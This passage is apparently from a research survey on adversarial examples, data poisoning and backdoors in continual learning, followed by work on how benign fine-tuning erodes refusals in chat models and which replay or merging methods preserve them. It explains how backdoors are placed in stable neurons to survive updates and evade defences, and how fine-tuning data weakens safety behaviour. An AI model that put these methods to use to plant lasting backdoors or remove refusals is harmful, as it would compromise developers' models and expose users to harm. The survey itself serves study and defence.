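The SAE attack is designed to keep working as the classifier is updated. It relies less on details of the first network and more on general features of the target class, which it takes from the image–text model CLIP. The attacker has the first version of the classifier and the names of all classes, but none of the training data. SAE searches for a single change meant to work on any image, and limits its size to 32/255, four times the usual limit.

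The table shows how often, in per cent, each attack produced the target label, averaged over ten versions of the classifier and nine continual learning methods. MI-FGSM is an iterative form of FGSM, and UnivIntruder also uses CLIP.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 21.64 | 20.84 |
| UnivIntruder | 32.49 | 2.11 |
| SAE | 50.07 | 29.71 |

The paper's headline gain of 31.28 points for SAE is over the average of six other attacks, some of which hardly worked. Over the best of those attacks on each dataset, SAE gains about 18 points on CIFAR-100 and about 9 on ImageNet-100. The averages also include the model version that the attacker used to build the adversarial examples. Without that version, SAE's average over both datasets falls from 39.9% to 35.45%.

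Methods that reduce forgetting can make attacks last longer, because preserving what the classifier learned about old classes can also preserve the attacker's target. On CIFAR-100, SAE succeeded 9.38% of the time when the classifier had no protection against forgetting, but 85.30% of the time with PodNet, a distillation method. However, several methods with higher clean accuracy than PodNet were less vulnerable.

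Adversarial training helped here too. With "skyscraper" as the target, it lowered SAE's success rate from 70.97% to 41.26% for iCaRL and from 62.35% to 51.26% for Foster, a method that expands the network. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points in both cases. Training a network at the usual budget of 8/255 does not necessarily make it resistant to changes four times as large.

### Poisoning that causes forgetting

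In continual learning, an attacker can introduce poisoned training data long after the network has learned the task they want to damage. If the goal is to make the network forget that task, the attack lowers accuracy on the task's unaltered images.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, made small changes to the training images of the last of five Permuted MNIST tasks, chosen to damage one earlier task and leave the others intact. Accuracy on the first task fell from 90.3% to 60.1% with EWC and from 91.0% to 51.9% with SI. Random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.6% with EWC and 91.5% with SI, so the direction of the changes mattered. Plain sequential training on clean data reached 80.6%, so the attack did more than cancel the benefit of EWC and SI.

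Accuracy on the other tasks changed by at most about 2.5 points. On Split-MNIST, the attack had much less effect, partly because the network had already forgotten most of the first task. With EWC, the attack lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 38.3%.

Han and colleagues emphasise that the defender may not notice the attack. Training on the new task looks normal, and the old data is no longer available for checking. A defender who is allowed to keep a small test set would detect the attack. With 100 images from the first task, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is far larger than the sampling error of about five percentage points.

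Liu and Ditzler (2023) first added images from earlier tasks, with wrong labels, to the new task's training data. Even a small number caused serious forgetting. Their stealthier attack, PACOL, slightly alters some of the new task's images so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled old images would. It adds no old images and leaves every label correct.

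They tested both attacks against EWC, SI and deep generative replay, on images of digits and house numbers and on Split-CIFAR10. They also tried to remove the poisoned images with filters that look for outliers, and found PACOL's images harder to detect than those of other attacks. This makes sense because PACOL's images are slightly altered new images with the right labels, so they don't look out of place in a new task the way old images with wrong labels do. A filter designed for PACOL might detect more of them.

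Han and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the current network and the training data of every task. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic attacker, who sees only the current task's data and has no access to the model or other tasks. Poisoning poses a related risk to language models that keep training on new text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that poisoned text can overwrite the factual knowledge represented inside these models.

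### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives those images a false label. The network learns to associate the trigger with the false label, and later gives that label to images that contain the trigger. Performance on ordinary images stays intact.

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, tested this on EWC with five Permuted MNIST tasks. They poisoned 1% of the training data in some or all of the later tasks, using a small visible mark as the trigger, and measured accuracy on the first task, whose training data was clean. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that marked and unmarked images were equally hard.

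| Poisoned tasks | No test images marked | Half marked | Marked images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 97.97 | 68.64 | 39 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.04 | 90.43 | 83 |
| 5 only | 98.05 | 91.36 | 85 |

Without any poisoning, accuracy was 97.79%, so a test on clean images would not expose the attack. When only the last task was poisoned, the network still classified about 85% of marked images correctly. Umer and colleagues call this attack severe, which overstates the result on this benchmark. On Split-MNIST, the same calculation gives about 54% accuracy on marked images, close to chance for two classes, regardless of how many of the later tasks were poisoned.

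They also describe the effect as forgetting. The network hasn't forgotten the first task, though, since it still recognises the clean images.

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) used an invisible trigger and again poisoned 1% of the data in every task after the first. On Rotated MNIST, accuracy on the first task fell from 87–97% to about 10% with all five methods they tested. They put the trigger on every test image except the zeros, and "zero" was also the false label, so 10% accuracy means that the network classified nearly every digit as a zero. Accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed.

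Two of the five methods use generative replay, which produces imitations of clean old images that tend to counteract the backdoor. The attacker got around this by placing marked images from the first task in the later tasks' data. Replay makes the attack harder because the attacker needs old data, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has that data.

### Why some backdoors fade and others persist

Umer and colleagues argue that a continual learner will retain a backdoor because methods for reducing forgetting also preserve false information. Their experiments don't test this, because the last task in both studies was always poisoned and no clean update followed that could have weakened the backdoor.

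In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) put three ordinary backdoors into the first task of Split-CIFAR10 and then trained the network on clean data. In an example with a picture of a dog, all three backdoors failed after a few tasks, and the network's attention moved from the trigger back to the dog.

The backdoors faded only partially across all images. With Learning without Forgetting, the three backdoors had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. Even if they succeeded every time on the first task, they must have averaged at least 66% over the other four.

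Guo and colleagues then designed backdoors to last. They found that the neurons that change very little during later training are mostly the ones that matter for the task already learned. In one ResNet-18, the weights of 200 such neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. A backdoor that depends on the stable neurons is therefore less likely to disappear.

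EWC makes the reason easy to see. If the new task's loss has slope $g$ along a weight and EWC gives that weight importance $F$, the two balance when the weight has moved by

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g}{\lambda F}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A weight with an importance of 100 moves only a hundredth as far as one with an importance of 1. EWC can't distinguish a weight that matters because it helps to recognise dogs from one that matters because it also holds a backdoor.

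Guo and colleagues placed a backdoor in a single task and tested it in 36 combinations of dataset, network and continual learning method. Average success rates were 82% to 95%, usually with a small loss of clean accuracy. When they chose neurons at random instead, the backdoor began to fail from the second task. Two existing backdoor defences reduced the success rate by about two percentage points at most, but the attack had been adapted to evade both.

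This attacker needs more than poisoned data. In one version, the attacker controls all training for one task, as someone who publishes pretrained weights might. In the other, the victim uses tampered training code for every task. The results therefore don't show that an outsider could plant a lasting backdoor by submitting a few images.

Ordinary backdoors weaken under clean updates, though further poisoning can renew them, but backdoors in protected weights can survive without further poisoning.

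Ordinary later training preserves neither a defence's robustness on old images nor a backdoor's link between a trigger and a label. But the backdoor is much easier to keep, because it needs only that one link, while robustness has to hold for all small changes to every old image. A defender therefore can't rely on updates to remove a backdoor, and the updates may remove the defence first. Guo and colleagues don't test whether robustness that depends on stable neurons would also last longer.

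### Why adversarial training doesn't solve poisoning

Adversarial training assumes that the training labels are right. If a label is false, the network learns to give the false answer for all perturbations within the budget, which makes the error harder to correct.

A trigger can also lie outside the perturbation budget. A small grey square on a black background may change a few pixels by half of the full range, while a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by only about 3%. A network can be perfectly robust within that budget and still respond to the square, so AutoAttack at 8/255 can't be expected to find the backdoor.

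Umer and Polikar's invisible trigger is an exception because it changes pixel values by only 0.03, just under 8/255. A network fully robust to changes of that size on the first task would ignore the trigger. But the network would have to stay robust while later poisoned tasks trained it to respond to the trigger, and Umer and Polikar don't test adversarially trained networks.

Attacks such as PACOL raise another problem, because adversarial training on the new task has no loss term for the old task that the attacker wants to damage. It might weaken some poisoned changes as a side effect, because it changes the same images again during training, but this is not guaranteed.

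### When defence against poisoning is possible

Most guarantees against poisoning assume an attacker who changes the dataset once, before training starts, as Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. A continual learner may face someone who watches each update and adapts. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a game between an attacker and a defender who uses weight regularisation. After task $t$, the weights are

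$$w_t=\underset{w}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the task's training data, with $n_t$ examples, and $\ell$ is the loss. The defender chooses the matrix $H_t$, which sets how strongly the weights resist change in each direction. The attacker adds a change $\eta_t$ to the data, whose average squared size can't exceed $M$. The attacker wants to raise the average error over all tasks, and the defender wants to lower it.

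Defence counts as possible if the excess error (the error above that of the best possible model) is guaranteed to approach zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. Whether it is possible depends on three properties of the attack. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed share of all tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed as $T$ grows. It is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. It is shifted if its changes have a consistent direction instead of averaging out to zero.

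| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | Can the defender guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Any | Yes | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | No | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes |

Hu and Duan prove the two negative results with a model that has to learn a single number. Each task supplies a noisy measurement $y_t$ of the true value, and the update is a weighted average:

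$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t)$$

The defender picks $c_t$, the weight given to each new measurement, between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value is 5, the model starts at 0, $c_t$ is always 0.5 and the attacker adds 1 to every measurement. Ignoring noise, the estimates are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, approaching 6. Giving new data less weight would slow the drift, but a defender who gives it too little never fully corrects the error in the starting value. The defender cannot tell from the data alone whether the true value is 5 with an attack or 6 without one.

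In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, but an attacker who poisons a tenth of them also counts as frequent. Against that attacker, if the defender weights all tasks equally, the error in the example approaches 0.1 instead of 1, which may be tolerable in practice.

Large random changes can also defeat the defender, because averaging over $T$ tasks divides the variance of the noise by at most $T$. If the attacker's noise has a variance of 100 over 100 tasks and 1,000 over 1,000 tasks, the average has a variance of at least 1 either way, so more data doesn't help.

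These limits apply to defenders who rely on regularisation alone. The model does not include the extra information a defender gets from a trusted set of clean examples.

### Two defences with guarantees

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification, which looks for unusually large weight updates. A large update may mean that the current task is poisoned, or that a clean task is correcting damage from an earlier one. The method combines the last two updates into a score that is unaffected by anything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the defender discards both updates and returns to the earlier weights.

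For linear regression, Hu and Duan prove that the excess error after $T$ tasks, $K$ of them poisoned, is at most proportional to $K^2/T$. For a fixed number of poisoned tasks, this bound shrinks as more tasks are learned. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the labels and that all tasks share the same true weights, so tasks never conflict and the main cause of forgetting is absent.

In more realistic experiments, Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. The method detected every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only a linear layer on top of a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. The full method stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or 300 trillion for ten million weights, so a large network would need an approximation.

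Discarding suspicious tasks doesn't work when nearly every task is poisoned, because little would be left to learn from. Hu and Duan instead adjust $H_t$ to defend against frequent attacks whose changes are bounded and average out to zero. The attacker does most damage by concentrating the changes in the directions where the weights react most strongly, so the defence makes the weights harder to change in those directions, which slows learning there. In a simplified case, the excess error falls as $1/T$ with both this defence and an EWC-like method, but this defence has a smaller constant when the data contains little information about some directions.

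Replay had mixed results in the same experiments. iCaRL outperformed EWC when ten tasks were poisoned, because retraining on its clean stored images repeatedly counteracted the poisoning. When the attack was frequent, iCaRL did worse than the regularisation methods. A memory filled during a long attack also contains poisoned images, and iCaRL has no penalty that limits how much each update changes the weights.

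Neither guarantee covers backdoors, because both concern average error, which a backdoor hardly changes. Verification might still detect a backdoor that caused an unusually large update, but poisoning 1% of a task's images may change the weights too little to be noticed. Hu and Duan don't test backdoors.

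## Robustness of pretrained and language models after further training

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers that learned every task from scratch. In practice, developers often fine-tune a large pretrained model, training it further on data for a new task. For image models, the question is whether they still resist adversarial examples after fine-tuning, while most studies of language models test whether they still refuse harmful requests.

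### Fine-tuning a robust image model

Fine-tuning can update every weight or freeze the pretrained part (the backbone) and train only a small number of parameters. The option that needs the least compute trains just a new final classifier. LoRA adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to some of the frozen weight matrices. Adapters are small extra layers, and visual prompts are trainable values added to the input of the network or its layers.

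Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared these options on Swin-B, a vision transformer whose backbone had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. They then fine-tuned the model on one new dataset at a time, using either clean images or adversarial training at 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on the new task under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

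| Trained part | CIFAR-10, clean fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning | Caltech-256, clean fine-tuning | Caltech-256, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.92 | 59.12 | 0.16 | 49.13 |
| Adapters | 4.26 | 55.70 | 3.90 | 52.73 |
| LoRA | 13.51 | 56.88 | 1.49 | 50.25 |
| Prompts | 14.62 | 57.38 | 11.50 | 53.07 |
| Final classifier only | 21.91 | 37.30 | 47.10 | 54.47 |

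Fine-tuning all weights on clean data left almost no robustness, as in small networks. Freezing the backbone and training only the classifier preserved much more, especially on Caltech-256, whose everyday objects resemble ImageNet's, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. Most of the robustness also disappeared with LoRA and adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged but add parts that alter the features reaching the classifier.

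These figures measure robustness on the new task, not how much robustness the model loses on ImageNet. Forgetting on the old task is easy to avoid if the backbone is frozen, because removing the added parts and restoring the old classifier recovers the original network exactly. But the system has to know which task each image belongs to, so this solves only the task-incremental problem.

PGD also makes the classifier-only option look more robust than it is. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, this option scored 45.45% under PGD after adversarial fine-tuning, the highest of six options. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, it scored 30.9% and came fifth. At 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, it scored 73.5% and came first. The robustness inherited from pretraining seems to extend little beyond the pretraining budget.

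Hua and colleagues recommend adversarially training the classifier first and then all the weights, so that a randomly initialised classifier doesn't distort the backbone's features. This raised average accuracy under PGD from 40.04% to 46.25% across five datasets. About two-thirds of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where the second stage apparently added nothing, since the final network had the same clean and AutoAttack accuracy as the network with only its classifier trained.

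Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Visual Prompting* that prompts on a frozen robust model can inherit some of its robustness too. However, their first tests used only the FGSM attack, and the prompts also inherited the model's lower clean accuracy.

### Starting from an ordinary image model

Most pretrained models have had no adversarial training, and it is hard to make up for that with small added modules. When Hua and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a non-robust Swin-B on Caltech-256, updating all weights gave 34.77% accuracy under PGD, while training only the classifier gave 0.60%. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning from such backbones often works poorly, even with small budgets, because the network starts adapting to the new task much later than usual.

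The choice of weights to update matters as well as their number. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) updates a scattered selection of existing weights. On CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B vision transformer, it beat LoRA by 2.83 points under PGD-20 while training 3.1 million weights instead of 4.7 million. On two other networks, it came within about a point of updating all the weights.

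*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) tracked an ordinary ViT while it trained on clean images. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, so the network was never robust by the usual standard. Across five datasets, updating all weights and updating only the classifier both gave a worse-than-average balance between clean and robust accuracy.

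### Refusal in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a robbery. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers helpfully. The term "attack" is loose, because many tests make the harmful request in plain words. Resistance to jailbreaks, which reword a request or embed it in other text to defeat the refusal, is a separate property and harder to achieve.

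In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models to measure how much this depends on the model and the data. The LoRA runs used only 1,600 harmless examples each. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for four of the models, as ranges over datasets and random seeds. The instruction data consists of general and coding requests with helpful answers.

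| Model | Before | Instruction data, LoRA | Maths or medical questions, LoRA | Instruction data, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 | – |

Instruction data caused most of the damage, and updating all weights caused more than LoRA did. Maths and medical questions were mostly safe, but maths problems raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. A provider therefore can't judge the risk from the type of data alone.

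### Is it forgetting?

A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but refuses less. To test which explanation holds, Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful requests from the original model's internal activations. They then applied the probe unchanged to every fine-tuned version.

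The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the last word of the request in all 138 versions. But just before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request, relative to the spread of the scores, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

The information about harm survives, so "forgetting" is accurate only if it means losing the behaviour. A probe can't show whether the model uses that information. The result was less clear-cut on requests from unfamiliar sources, where weakened models kept a median of 84% of the separation even at the end of the request.

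Another approach is to make harmful answers harder to produce. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions that had some weights removed. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, Llama-3.1-8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.300 out of 1, and its pruned version scored 0.036. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned.

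### Continual learning methods for keeping refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety training as the first task and training on a customer's harmless data as the second. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems or code. Memory-based methods stored safety examples equal in number to 5% of the new data (250 examples for maths). MagMax merges weights after training, keeping the larger of the two tasks' changes to each weight.

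| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

As with images, methods with a memory did best and EWC did poorly. A-GEM did far better than it had on Split-CIFAR10 without task labels, perhaps because it had only one earlier behaviour to preserve and one new task to learn.

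A-GEM was weaker when a tenth of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with helpful answers. Its attack success rate after training on maths rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for DER. LwF seemed unaffected, but its three reported rates are identical with and without the poisoned data, which may be a copying error. With a fifth of the data poisoned, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

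DER stores the old model's logits, so its success depends on how safe that model was. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the effect of the old model's safety from the effect of training on new refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, and replayed the same 500 safety examples during each task. The table shows percentages averaged over three task orders. "Over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

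| Training | Mistral-7B, attack success | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay of written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Replay matching old logits (DER) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER kept both models close to their original behaviour, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Replaying written refusals lowered that rate far below its starting point, so it taught Mistral new behaviour as well as preserving the old. However, Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar with every method, so measuring only those scores would not have exposed this problem.

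Without replay, Llama became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, so part of the caution that fine-tuning removed was excessive. Task order also affected the attack success rate. Training on science questions first raised Llama's rate to 10.4%, but the rate averaged 47.7% after task orders that ended with science questions.

### Projection and merging

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested SafeLoRA, which projects finished LoRA updates onto directions taken from the difference between a model's weights before and after its original instruction training. On Llama, it cut the attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting didn't help Mistral, but a stricter one brought Mistral's attack success rate back to about its starting level in the one task order tested.

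Gradient projection can also be used to protect general skills during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats these skills as the old task and removes the parts of each safety update that would interfere with them.

Merging requires no change to the fine-tuning process. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) combines the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which also restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the layers where safety has degraded, using a separate safety-trained model. It reports a better balance between safety and task performance than other defences on four language models. MagMax's weaker results in the table above suggest that the merging method matters, although the three methods were not tested side by side.

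### Where the comparison with images fails

Robust accuracy and certificates have a precise meaning for images because an image attack has a perturbation budget, but text has no equally simple limit. Someone can change every word of a request without changing its meaning, or make a harmless question harmful by changing one word, as when "How do I kill a process?" becomes "How do I kill a person?" A limit on changes to text embeddings, such as the one Liu and colleagues used, doesn't cover all the ways to reword a sentence.

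Experiments on text classifiers are the closest equivalent to the image experiments, because each input has a correct label. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compares ten pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, using six attack methods. Fine-tuning made the eight models based on the BERT architecture less robust and the two based on Electra more robust.

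A chat model needs to do more than refuse. One that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, so that rate means little without over-refusal and task scores. Attack success and over-refusal rates also depend on automated judges, because there is no single correct answer to compare responses with.

The most important distinction is between plain harmful requests and reworded ones. A model that stops refusing plain requests resembles a classifier that loses clean accuracy. A model that still refuses them but becomes easier to jailbreak would be the counterpart of robustness forgetting. If fine-tuning lowered refusals from 99% to 98% on plain requests and from 80% to 40% on reworded ones, a test with only plain requests would show the 1-point drop but miss the 40-point drop.

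Alssum and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado all used fixed sets of requests, and none tested an attacker who adapts the wording to the fine-tuned model. Replaying refusals of plain requests might also help against jailbreaks, or it might teach the model to refuse only familiar wording.
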